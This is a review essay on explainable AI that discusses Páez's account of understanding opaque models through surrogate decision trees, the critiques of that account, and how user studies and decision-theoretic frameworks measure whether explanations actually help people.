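Researchers have to decide what an explanation should do for people before they can test it on them. Páez thinks it should help them understand the model. He complains that there are many proposals about which attributes make a model interpretable, but no account of what it means for a person to understand one. His article is about opaque models, such as neural networks, and the surrogates that imitate them. He expects most of his conclusions to extend to models that are opaque only to some users, which would include a large decision tree, but he doesn't work this out.

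### From explanation to understanding

The argument has four premises:

1. People explain a model in order to make it understandable to somebody.
2. An explanation, in the sense traditional in the philosophy of science, must be true.
3. Nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model's decisions.
4. People can understand something through a representation that isn't strictly true.

Páez concludes that researchers should aim for understanding, whether or not they achieve it through explanations in the traditional sense.

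Philosophers require explanations to be true to exclude failed theories. Without this requirement, Ptolemy's astronomy would count as an explanation of how the planets move. Páez argues that we can't meet this requirement for a neural network, because even with the training data and all the weights, we can't work out why it made a particular decision. He adds that many such models involve randomness in their training.

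This is the weakest part of the argument. A network trained with some randomness can still give the same output for the same input every time, and its owner can record every operation along the way. That record would be true, like the complete list of parameters that Gilpin and colleagues describe, but far too long for anyone to follow. The obstacle is therefore length, but Páez's conclusion still holds, because a true account that nobody can follow doesn't make the model understandable, and people still need something shorter and less exact.

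Páez's best example of a helpful falsehood is a subway map. It changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, but it must show the right lines, stations and connections. He borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for such representations, and stresses that whether one is true enough depends on its purpose.

Other philosophers object that we can't understand why something happened if we are wrong about the cause. Pritchard's example is a man who thinks vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. The theory is strictly false, yet the engineer can surely understand why the bridge fell. Both examples are convincing because Newton's theory is wrong by a negligible amount for a bridge, whereas the homeowner has the wrong cause altogether.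 A surrogate tree can make either kind of error, by putting a threshold slightly too high or by splitting on a feature the network ignores.

### Three kinds of understanding

*Understanding why* concerns a single fact or decision. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is warming. Páez says this person understands why only if they can also answer questions such as how an eruption the size of Krakatoa would affect temperatures.

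*Objectual understanding* is a grasp of a whole system and how its parts depend on each other. A passenger who understands a subway network in this way can find another route when a station closes.

*Functional understanding* is about purpose. For example, an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it to wake her up, while the mechanistic explanation is that a circuit has connected the buzzer to a power source. Functional understanding of an AI model covers what the model is for and which inputs go with which decisions, but not how the model turns inputs into decisions.

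Páez argues that understanding why is a local form of objectual understanding. Nobody can answer the question about Krakatoa without knowing something about the atmosphere. Similarly, a loan applicant who wants to understand a refusal needs to know what the model would have done with a different application, which he thinks takes some grasp of the model as a whole. He doubts she can get this by changing one input at a time and watching the output, because her generalisations would have "a very weak inductive base".

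He therefore prefers surrogate models, trees included, to purely functional explanations. He gives several reasons:

- A model may have learned patterns that held in past data but won't hold in future data, and a record of accurate predictions doesn't reveal this.
- If a model causes harm, a court can't assign responsibility without knowing why it produced the result.
- Developers are more likely to tailor functional explanations to what users like and expect, which makes the explanations prone to oversimplification and bias.

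He makes an exception for cases like film recommendations, where users may reasonably not care about the mechanism.

The worry about tailoring applies to measuring interpretability by asking people what they prefer. Páez cites psychological evidence that people often favour functional reasoning and seem to find it less demanding, so the explanations he considers most likely to mislead could score well in a survey of preferences.

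Páez draws too sharp a contrast between surrogates and functional explanations. Researchers usually fit a surrogate tree to the opaque model's inputs and outputs, so the tree, like a functional explanation, records only which inputs go with which decisions. It summarises many more cases than an applicant could try by hand, and it shows how features combine, but it doesn't reveal the model's mechanism. A developer can also tailor a tree to users' tastes.

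### What follows for size measures

According to Páez, the best surrogate depends partly on the users' background knowledge, expertise and available time. Suppose a hospital gives the same tree of depth four to a sepsis specialist with an hour to study it and to a patient's relative with five minutes. The specialist will probably understand it better, but the depth is four for both. Any other number computed from the tree alone would also be the same for both readers, so it can't measure how well each one understands the tree.

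This counts against any universal threshold, such as the depth of four that Nemecek and colleagues called reasonable, but depth may still be useful for comparing trees. If every reader found deeper trees harder, depth would rank trees correctly for everyone, even if some readers gave up at depth three and others at depth ten. Only experiments can show whether readers do find deeper trees harder, and the existing ones support path length more strongly than maximum depth.

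Páez doesn't rule out such rankings. He accepts that surrogates may have "some identifiable, permanent features" that help people understand them, and he wants researchers to study the complexity of rule sets, tables and trees with users of different backgrounds. He doesn't discuss tree depth as a measure. When he writes that the best "proxy method" depends on the users, he means a surrogate model, so the remark is not a judgment on proxy measures.

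He sets three conditions for a good surrogate:

- It must fit the opaque model well enough in accuracy and reliability.
- It must come with enough information about its limitations.
- Its intended users must find it acceptably comprehensible.

Researchers can compute how closely the tree fits the network without any users, but they need users to establish comprehensibility. A developer can easily disclose the tree's limitations, for example by printing a warning that it disagrees with the network in one case out of five, but the warning only helps readers who know what to do with it. Páez also notes that fit and comprehensibility have to be balanced against each other. When an algorithm gives up some fit for a shallower tree, researchers can measure the loss of fit, but they can't measure the gain in comprehensibility without a test on users.

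### Can a false model give real understanding?

Páez was partly answering Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), they also compared surrogates to scientific models, but thought the comparison counted against surrogates. A scientific model is useful to experts who know where it is inaccurate, but a layperson who doesn't know a surrogate's limits may think it describes how the system works everywhere.

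They illustrate the danger with an example from Miller. Someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Hearing that it has three wings won't change their mind, since they'll think it has probably lost one, but hearing that it has two might make them think of a fly. They would accept that it is a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. A linear surrogate can't represent this reasoning because it gives legs and wings one weight each. It would mislead even though, with just two features, it would be about as small as a model can be.

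Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend telling people what would have changed the decision, for example that a slightly higher income would have led to a loan. One method they describe searches for an alternative case *c* by solving

min over *c*, max over *λ*: *λ* · (*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + *d*(*c*, *x*)

where *x* is the person's actual data, *f* is the opaque model, *T* is the desired output and *d* is the distance between the two cases. The multiplier *λ* makes it costly to miss *T*, so the search favours the nearest case that would get the desired result. This avoids the problem of approximation, because the answer comes from the opaque model itself. But it returns only one alternative, which may not be relevant to the person asking. The distance *d* is also supposed to ensure that the change is one a person can comprehend, which makes it another proxy measure. In a later article, Páez reports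 a 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating such explanations included user studies.

Páez agrees with Mittelstadt and colleagues that users must know a surrogate's limits. They differ mainly on whether laypeople can learn enough about those limits, and neither article tests this.

Rudin makes a more basic objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that Rudin holds that such explanations "must be wrong" and that we should stop using opaque models where the stakes are high. A surrogate that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it, so any surrogate worth having alongside the original will sometimes disagree with it.

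Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates work differently from the models they imitate and sometimes give different outputs, but he argues that they can still provide significant understanding. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted, and students still learn something real from it about pressure and volume. A model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Those assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-run benefit of returning favours.

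Fleisher argues that LIME's explanations simplify in similar ways. They set the weights of unimportant features to zero, which signals that those features made no relevant difference. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was using the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies, and this was enough to show that the classifier would fail on other photographs.

The comparison with science is weaker for lay readers. A false assumption works as a signal in science because any competent user can see that it is false. Physicists, for example, know that molecules interact even when a model assumes they don't. LIME considers mostly small changes, so a large change in a feature with no bar on its chart might still reverse a loan decision. An applicant looking at the chart doesn't know this and may think that the feature could never matter.

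Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle. He concedes that different methods often pick out different features as most important for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare so far. He also agrees with Rudin that we have strong reason to use a simple model directly wherever it is about as accurate as an opaque one. A small tree used this way can't misrepresent a hidden model, though people may still fail to understand the tree.

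Some simplifications mislead. *SIDEs* describes a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. The Dutch health institute later dropped this simplification because it shifted too much blame from highways to farms. The ideal gas law is also false, so Sullivan concludes that we should judge a simplification by its limits and the context of its use.

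This makes it harder to check whether a surrogate fits. For example, Wu and colleagues' tree for deaths among sepsis patients sometimes disagreed with the network. For the same overall rate of agreement, the tree might still be a useful simplification if the disagreements were spread evenly over all kinds of patients, but it would mislead doctors about elderly patients if most of the disagreements involved them.

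### Understanding as something people can do

According to Fleisher, Krishnan (2020) doubts that research on interpretability is useful because there is no agreement about what the word means. Fleisher's remedy is to call a model interpretable for a particular person if that person can understand it well enough. This fits Páez's view that the reader matters, but it helps only if understanding is easier to recognise than interpretability. Philosophers also disagree about what understanding is, and somebody still has to decide how much of it is enough.

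Understanding may be testable, because many philosophers link it to an ability. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, calls an explanation good to the extent that its audience can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The explanation must also be reasonably accurate, which rules out persuasive falsehoods. The answers must not be lucky guesses, and an examiner can check this by varying the questions.

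One of Kim's examples shows that such questions are hard to write. An AI classifies a bird as a cardinal, and explains that a scarlet tanager looks the same but has black wings. The audience must say what would happen if the bird had black wings. Kim marks "less likely to be a cardinal" as correct and "more likely to be a Scarlet Tanager" as wrong. The explanation supports both answers, so someone who understood it perfectly could be marked wrong.

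Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, also treats understanding as an ability to use a model and to reason about what would change its output. He compares very simple surrogates, such as short rule lists and small trees, to the toy models of science. Trees can grow too large to count as toy surrogates, and he says that only user studies can show where this happens. He makes such testing a condition for calling a tree a toy surrogate, so being small is not enough. This demand is clearer than any in his earlier article.

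He also argues that toy surrogates differ from the usual idealisations in science. Scientists use some simplifications only until better computers or mathematics let them restore the detail, but restoring all of a surrogate's detail would bring back the opaque model. Other simplifications keep only the true causes that made a difference. Páez says surrogates can't do this because many can be equally accurate, and there is no known ground truth for choosing between them.

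The last claim is doubtful, because a surrogate can be checked against the outputs of the opaque model. Páez supports his claim with a remark by Letham and colleagues (2015) about rule lists, but they trained those lists to predict strokes directly, not to imitate another model. Still, several different trees may imitate the same network about equally well. A developer could then pick the one that makes the network look most reasonable, and users might understand that tree perfectly.

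Páez's main example is a tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from an opaque model of diabetes risk. They tested it on people, who answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a rule list. Páez suggests that patients could use the tree to improve their habits, since it shows that lower cholesterol combined with less tobacco can change their classification. But he admits that surrogate models don't supply causal information, so a patient could answer every question about the tree correctly and still be wrong about what would protect her from diabetes.

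## Tests with people and where they mislead

If understanding is an ability, researchers can test it by giving people tasks. They can ask people to choose between explanations, predict a model's output, work out what would change that output, look for errors, or make real decisions with the model's help. An explanation can score well on one task and badly on another, so the choice of task affects the conclusion.

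### What each test measures

In a choice test, a person sees two explanations and picks the better one, and the score is the share of people who pick each. Piltaver and colleagues used a version of this test for their pairs of trees. It takes very little time and needs no correct answer, but without a correct answer it can't show whether anyone understood either explanation.

Forward simulation has a correct answer, the model's actual output, but it is easy to run badly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanations reveal the output. LIME, for example, displays a predicted probability, and someone who copies it will score well without learning anything about the model. People can also score well by ignoring the explanation and giving the true label. One of Hase and Bansal's networks predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and is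 right about 83% of the time, so on a random sample of cases, a participant who always gave the true label would match its output about 83% of the time.

They used the following procedure to prevent this:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the true answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
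3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The model was wrong on half of the new inputs, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. An explanation's score is the change in accuracy between steps two and four. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. This is slightly too strong, because participants also got a second look at the examples. The test also depends on memory, and some participants said it was hard to remember what they had learned.

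To test counterfactual simulation, Hase and Bansal showed people an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and asked what the model would predict for the altered version. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that people make the change themselves, but that is harder to run with many participants. The test comes close to what a rejected loan applicant wants to know, which is whether a different application would have been approved. However, it covers only the changes the experimenter picks, and these can be strange. One film review in the study became "simple in form but vibrant with devoid events".

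Error detection can mean checking whether an output follows from the model's rules, which is forward simulation with a yes/no answer. It can also mean noticing that the model is wrong about the world, as a doctor would with the rule about asthma and pneumonia.

A test on the real task measures how well users decide, and a good result can have many causes. The experimenter needs one group without the AI and another with the AI but no explanations. Otherwise, the explanations may get credit for the effect of the AI's advice.

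It can also be hard to know what the real task is. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined decisions with an AI's help, and catalogued 60 actions they might take. A test of the final decision alone would miss actions such as calling a pharmacist or messaging a colleague. Mansi and colleagues suggest that developers state which action each piece of information should lead to, then check whether users take it.

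Explanations written by people are a useful baseline because they help show why an algorithm's explanations fail. If an expert's explanation improves decisions and an algorithm's does not, the algorithm is probably at fault. If neither does, the task may leave little room for any explanation to help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The experts' explanations changed accuracy by an estimated zero percentage points for both kinds of review, and the algorithms' changed it by between −2 and +1 points, so the results don't justify blaming the algorithms alone.

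### The same people on three tasks

Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, gave the same 271 people three kinds of question. A system recommended a restaurant to five imaginary friends, using their ratings of ten restaurants. Depending on the participant's group, it chose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one whose lowest rating was highest, or the one with the most ratings above three stars. Participants saw no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or that sentence with a bar chart. After six practice rounds, they answered two questions of each kind.

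| Question | No explanation | Sentence | Sentence and chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which restaurant will the system recommend? | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| What would change the recommendation? | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Is this recommendation correct? | 82% | 91% | 84% |

The explanations had no significant effect on the combined score or on how well people thought they understood the system. People could see all the friends' ratings and earlier recommendations, which may have been enough to work out the rule.

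People without an explanation were most accurate on error detection, but those questions had two possible answers and the others had four or more. A standard correction for guessing is (accuracy − *g*) / (1 − *g*), where *g* is the chance of guessing correctly. Their corrected score is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64 for error detection and, with four options, (0.73 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.64 for forward simulation, so guessing could account for the whole difference. Counterfactual questions remain much harder, with a corrected score of 0.36. They also took people nearly two minutes each, compared with less than one minute for the others. Waterschoot and Tintarev suggest that people had to simulate the system several times to answer one.

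Reporting only error detection would therefore make the system look well understood, while reporting only counterfactual questions would suggest that people got about half of it wrong. Participants also thought they understood the system less well after answering the questions, so asking them earlier would have produced a more flattering result.

### Which explanations help people predict a model

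Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates. The first was LIME. The second, Anchor, gives a short rule that is usually sufficient for the prediction. The third compares the input with a typical example, or prototype, the fourth shows a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction, and the fifth combines the other four. The models being explained classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000.

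Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18. The combined explanation had no clear effect. Hase and Bansal report 20 such estimates. Even if no explanation helped, about one of them would be significant by chance, so both positive results need replication.

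In one failure, the network had classified a review as positive, and Anchor explained this with a single word, "bittersweet". In the altered review, "teary" replaced that word and the prediction became negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants with the altered one. A measure of length would still give this explanation an excellent score because it is only one word long.

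Participants also rated from one to seven how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. They rated LIME and the combined explanation highest, although the combined explanation did not clearly improve their predictions. For reviews, a rating of five rather than four was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for incomes was almost the same. This rules out a strong relationship between ratings and accuracy in Hase and Bansal's data, though they acknowledge that it doesn't prove ratings are useless. In their survey of user studies, Rong and colleagues likewise found that explanations tended to improve how well people felt they understood, but had mixed effects on objective tests of understanding.

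### From predicting the AI to making the decision

Buçinca and colleagues directly tested whether results on a simplified task carry over to actual decisions. They ran two online experiments with the same 24 pictures of plates of food. In both, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. Simulating the AI let the researchers choose when it made mistakes.

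Everyone who got explanations saw two kinds, 12 times each. One showed four other plates the AI classed as similar, which left people to draw their own conclusion. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the explanation often showed why, for example that the AI had mistaken beets for bacon.

In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content of each plate and predicted the AI's answer. The AI judged 75% of the plates correctly. In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations.

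| Outcome | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: similar plates | Own decision: ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the similar plates when they had to predict the AI's decision, and the ingredients when they had to decide for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

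The accuracy results are less striking. In the prediction experiment, people scored 64% with either explanation. In the decision experiment, the difference between the two explanations was again not significant, either overall or when the AI was right (78% with similar plates and 81% with ingredients). The only accuracy result that the simplified task failed to reveal was that people resisted the AI's mistakes better when they saw similar plates. That failure is important, since catching mistakes is a main reason for wanting explanations, but it is narrower than the claim that the simplified task did not predict the results of the real one.

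The evidence against relying on people's preferences is stronger. In the decision experiment, people caught fewer errors with the explanation they preferred and trusted. A designer who followed the preferences from the prediction experiment would have chosen the better explanation for catching errors, but only by luck.

Explanations helped overall. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with only its recommendations, and 74% with explanations too. But if the AI was again right 75% of the time, people could have done as well by always agreeing with it.

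Overall accuracy can also hide the fact that an explanation is dangerous. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, and take the percentages at face value. People's expected accuracy is then 0.81*p* + 0.48(1 − *p*) with ingredients and 0.78*p* + 0.63(1 − *p*) with similar plates. It is higher with ingredients when *p* exceeds about 0.83, even though people miss more of the AI's errors with them. Experimenters should therefore report people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI is wrong.

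Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because the tasks require different amounts of effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI, but someone judging a plate can ignore it and accept the recommendation. A study with 11 people supports this. They made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction experiment. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. The support is weak, however, because most participants were graduate students, and they tended to accept more of the AI's errors with similar plates, the opposite of the online result.

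A simplified task is also a proxy, even though it involves people. It measures what people can do with an explanation when they have to use it, but a judge given a printed tree and a recommendation may read only the recommendation. Much of the evidence that people work faster with small trees and rule sets comes from simplified tasks.

### What doctors prefer and what they accept

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, studied intended users with real cases, but not during treatment. Ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia each reviewed ten COVID-19 patients and an AI's prediction of whether each patient needed to stay in hospital. For every patient, they saw three explanations: a chart of the most important features made with a method called SHAP, a small decision tree fitted around the patient's case, and a diagram of a probabilistic model called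 a Bayesian network.

The doctors liked SHAP best. Infectious disease specialists chose it 72% of the time, while emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the tree 36%. One emergency doctor liked that the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors follow in their heads. He and a colleague, who both thought aloud, spent an average of more than 30 seconds on each tree and 17 seconds on each SHAP chart.

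Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half of the AI's predictions were wrong. The doctors knew that the AI had made some mistakes, but they agreed with 86% of its predictions. In every 100 reviews, they disagreed with 14 predictions. Even if all 14 were wrong, the doctors still accepted 36 of the 50 wrong predictions.

This is a reason to be wary of preferences, but it doesn't show that SHAP misled anyone. The doctors gave their verdict after seeing all three explanations, and no group worked without explanations. The doctors also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have made them trust the AI. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been close calls. Comparing the methods would require the doctors' decisions before and after each explanation, which Bergomi and colleagues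 recommend collecting in future studies.

### Rewarding persuasion

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) argues that tests with people can make explanations worse. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People trust and understand a model more easily if it matches what they already believe. If their beliefs are wrong, an explanation can score better by agreeing with them than by describing the model accurately. Researchers can then unintentionally increase this bias by publishing the methods with the best scores, which others copy.

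This could happen with one of the restaurant explanations. When the system chose the restaurant whose lowest rating was highest, participants read that nobody in the group had "a real problem with it". That is false if every restaurant has at least one bad rating, but people would probably still like it more than an explanation of the actual rule.

Misleading explanations can increase trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

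Herman proposes two remedies. In one, researchers make the most faithful explanation they can, check it without people, and only then adapt it to the user. For example, they might fit a tree of depth 40 and cut it to depth 10. They can then measure how much faithfulness the tree loses, and use tests with people only to judge what the cut gains. This is a sensible way to separate the two questions. But a tree cut to depth 10 may be less faithful than the best tree of that depth, and with up to 1,024 leaves it may still be unreadable.

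The other remedy is to put the user's expectations into the training objective, with a term such as

*C* · Σ (*y*ᵤ(*xᵢ*) − *ŷ*ₑ(*xᵢ*))²

where *y*ᵤ is what the user expects for input *xᵢ*, *ŷ*ₑ is what the explanation predicts, and *C*, between zero and one, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgment. This makes the amount of persuasion visible and adjustable. However, Herman admits that users' knowledge is expensive to collect and that any trait left out of the objective can still bias the result. With a high *C*, the method also does deliberately what she warns about.

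Her objection is strongest against ratings and choices, where an explanation can score well just by pleasing the participant. It is much weaker against simulation, because participants who believe a false explanation will make wrong predictions about the model and score lower, provided that the test includes cases where the explanation implies a different output from the model's. Hase and Bansal's balanced sample matters for this reason.

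Researchers can also check faithfulness directly. Bergomi and colleagues found that SHAP matched the model's output in all 50 cases and the small trees matched it in 48. This check catches explanations that give a different answer from the model's, but it can miss those that reach the right output for the wrong reasons. Combining simulation with faithfulness checks still protects well against the problem Herman describes, and small trees need both as much as any other explanation does.

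### Samples, questions and money

Many studies are too small for a negative result to mean much. Hase and Bansal assigned as few as three tests to some of their ten combinations of data and explanation. Their typical margin of error was about ten percentage points, so they could easily have missed an improvement of five points, which would matter in a hospital. Waterschoot and Tintarev calculated in advance that they needed 257 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, but their 271 may have been too few to detect a small one.

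Hase and Bansal required their student participants to have taken a course in computer science or statistics because the explanations involved conditional probabilities. This was reasonable for comparing methods among people who could follow the explanations, but a loan applicant without that training might get nothing from the same LIME chart.

The wording of questions can also raise ratings. Bergomi and colleagues asked doctors how much they agreed that "I find the explanation intuitively understandable", with no negative statement to balance it. Waterschoot and Tintarev's participants rated whether they understood how the model predicts "the best recommendation", which assumes that the recommendation is good. Such bias does less harm when researchers use the same question to compare two explanations, since it should affect both, than when they report a high average as proof that people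 understand.

Cost justifies skipping some tests with people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues paid participants $2 each in the prediction experiment and $5 each in the decision experiment, less than $1,000 in total, not counting fees and their own time. Most research groups could afford that. Tests with doctors are much harder to arrange, and they concede that requiring realistic tasks for every new method could slow the field down. They want cheaper tests that predict the results of realistic ones. Finding such tests would require running both kinds and comparing the results.

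### What an explanation is worth for a decision

Even a well-run test on the real task leaves open how much of the possible improvement an explanation achieved. A gain of three percentage points in decision accuracy may be nearly all that was possible or hardly any of it. Guo and colleagues propose measuring the gain against what was attainable.

They start with a decision problem. There is an unknown state *s*, such as whether a patient is ill, a set of actions *a*, such as treating or not treating, and a utility *u*(*a*, *s*), which says how good each action is in each state. An ideal decision-maker who sees some information *V*, and knows how often each state goes with it, achieves on average

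*R*(*V*) = E[ max over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* ] ]

In other words, they choose the best action for each possible *V*, and the formula averages the results. Without any information about the case, they must take the same action every time and achieve *R*(∅). Guo and colleagues then define three values:

- The *theoretic value* is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), where *X* is everything known about the case. This is the most that good use of the information could add.
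- The *human-complementary value* is *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*), where *A* is the decision that people make without the explanation. This is the room for improvement that remains.
- The *behavioural value* is *B*(with) − *B*(without), the average utility that people actually achieve with the explanation minus what they achieve without it.

The theoretic value does not take the explanation into account. The explanation is computed from the case and the prediction, so it adds no information to them, and Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from it. Explanations can help only because people don't make ideal use of the case and the prediction.

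Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, 40 of them ill. A correct decision about whether to treat a patient scores one and a wrong decision scores zero. A doctor who knows nothing about individual patients does best by treating nobody, and is right about 60. Two test results, read together, pick out 40 patients, 35 of whom are ill. Only five of the other 60 are ill. A doctor who used the tests perfectly would treat the 40 and be right about 35 + 55 = 90 patients. The theoretic value is therefore 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

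In practice, without an explanation, the doctors treat 25 of the 40 ill patients and 10 of the 60 healthy ones, so they are right about 75. No one could use these decisions better than by following them, so *R*(*A*) is also 0.75 and the attainable gain is 0.15. The hospital then gives the doctors a small tree, and they are right about 78. The realised gain is 0.03, a fifth of what was attainable, so the hospital should look for a better tree or better training. If the doctors had already been right about 88 patients, the attainable gain would have been only 0.02, and the hospital could have learned little about the tree from a disappointing result.

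These limits assume that the doctors know nothing relevant beyond the recorded data. A doctor who can see that a patient looks unwell might beat *R*(*X*). Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether people's decisions contain relevant information that the data don't and, if so, including those decisions in the benchmark.

They applied the framework to two earlier experiments with people. In one, a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, participants had to identify fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, they captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by seven, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Much of the gain may therefore have had nothing to do with the model's reasons. Comparing an explanation with a meaningless one is thus as useful as comparing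 it with an expert's.

The other experiment was Bansal and colleagues' study of book and beer reviews, where explanations hardly changed accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost no information to people's own decisions, and say their framework would have predicted the failure. That claim is stronger than their theory supports, because they argue elsewhere that an explanation with little information of its own can still help people notice something in the case. A low score on this measure therefore doesn't guarantee failure.

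Two further demonstrations involved no human decisions. In the first, a medical example, Guo and colleagues generated the doctors' decisions by applying rules to radiology reports. In the second, a language model simulated a person judging whether an AI model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed between one and five features of the model's internal activity. The information in the lists stopped increasing after about three features, but the simulated judge kept improving up to five, with a gain of four percentage points. If people behaved the same way, the shortest list with all the information would not be the most useful one, but this experiment can't show that they do.

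The framework improves on a bare accuracy score because it distinguishes a poor explanation from a task with no room for improvement. Its main difficulty is specifying the utility function. Doshi-Velez and Kim base their case for interpretability on goals that nobody can fully specify, and nobody can write a complete utility function for such goals. Guo and colleagues offer a worst-case calculation for when it's unclear how bad different errors are. This helps a hospital that doesn't know how much worse a missed illness is than an unnecessary treatment, but not one that has overlooked a factor, such as whether patients will keep to the treatment.

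## Measures fitted to people's responses

A hospital can't test thousands of candidate trees on its doctors, and counting leaves doesn't show which trees the doctors would find easiest to understand. Some researchers have instead collected a limited number of responses from people and used them to choose or calibrate a measure, which a computer can then apply to all the other models.

### Putting people into the search

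Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, look for the model *M* that maximises

*p*(*X* | *M*) · *p*(*M*)

where *X* is the data. The first factor is high if the model is accurate, and the second, called the prior, is high if the model is interpretable. Researchers usually write the prior down as a formula, such as a penalty on leaves. Lage and colleagues estimate it from people's behaviour instead:

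1. They train many different models and keep the accurate ones. For each of three datasets they trained 500 decision trees with randomly chosen settings, such as a maximum depth between one and seven. On census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, a tree had to be at least 80% accurate.
2. They show people one of these trees with several inputs, ask them to predict the tree's output, and time them. This is forward simulation.
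3. They estimate the response times for the untested trees with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from the values of similar cases and also says how uncertain each prediction is. Two trees count as similar if they give similar importance to the same features.
4. They pick the untested tree with the lowest value of *μ* − *κσ*, where *μ* is its predicted response time, *σ* is the uncertainty and *κ* is a constant. They test that tree on people and go back to step three.

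The score of a model on one input *x* is

score(*x*, *M*) = *T* − *t*(*x*, *M*), or 0 if *t*(*x*, *M*) is greater than *T*

where *t* is the mean time people take and *T* is a cap. The model's overall score is the average over the inputs.

Suppose the cap is 60 seconds. People take 15 seconds with tree A on one input and 25 on another, so it scores 45 and 35, an average of 40. With tree B they take 10 and 70 seconds, so it scores 50 and 0, an average of 25, which makes tree A better. The Gaussian process then predicts 22 seconds for tree C, with an uncertainty of 2, and 26 seconds for tree D, with an uncertainty of 9. With *κ* = 1, the value Lage and colleagues used, C gets 20 and D gets 17, so people test D next. D will probably be slower than C, but so little is known about it that it could be much faster.

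The score depends only on speed, so people who answer quickly but wrongly make a tree look better. This did little harm in the experiments, where accuracy was always above 85%, but it could matter with harder models. Lage and colleagues note that one could replace the timed task with another, such as error detection.

Lage and colleagues also extend the method to neural networks by fitting a small surrogate tree around each input and testing that tree. If nearly all the nearby inputs get the same prediction, the tree has nothing to separate, and the network receives the maximum score for that input. A network can therefore score well partly because few inputs lie near a boundary between classes, even if no one understands its predictions. They tried this version only in simulations.

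### What people's response times added

The simulations used four size measures: average path length, the average number of distinct features on a path, the number of nodes, and the number of features in the whole model. Lage and colleagues treated one measure as if it were true interpretability, found the model that scored best on it, and checked how that model ranked on the others. Some of the ranks were very poor, so an algorithm that minimised the wrong measure could easily miss the best model.

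They then computed the right measure on only a few inputs. This often identified the best model more reliably than computing the wrong measure exactly, which is encouraging for researchers who can run only a small study. However, the only source of error in this simulation was the choice of inputs, whereas real people also differ from each other, which proved to be the bigger problem.

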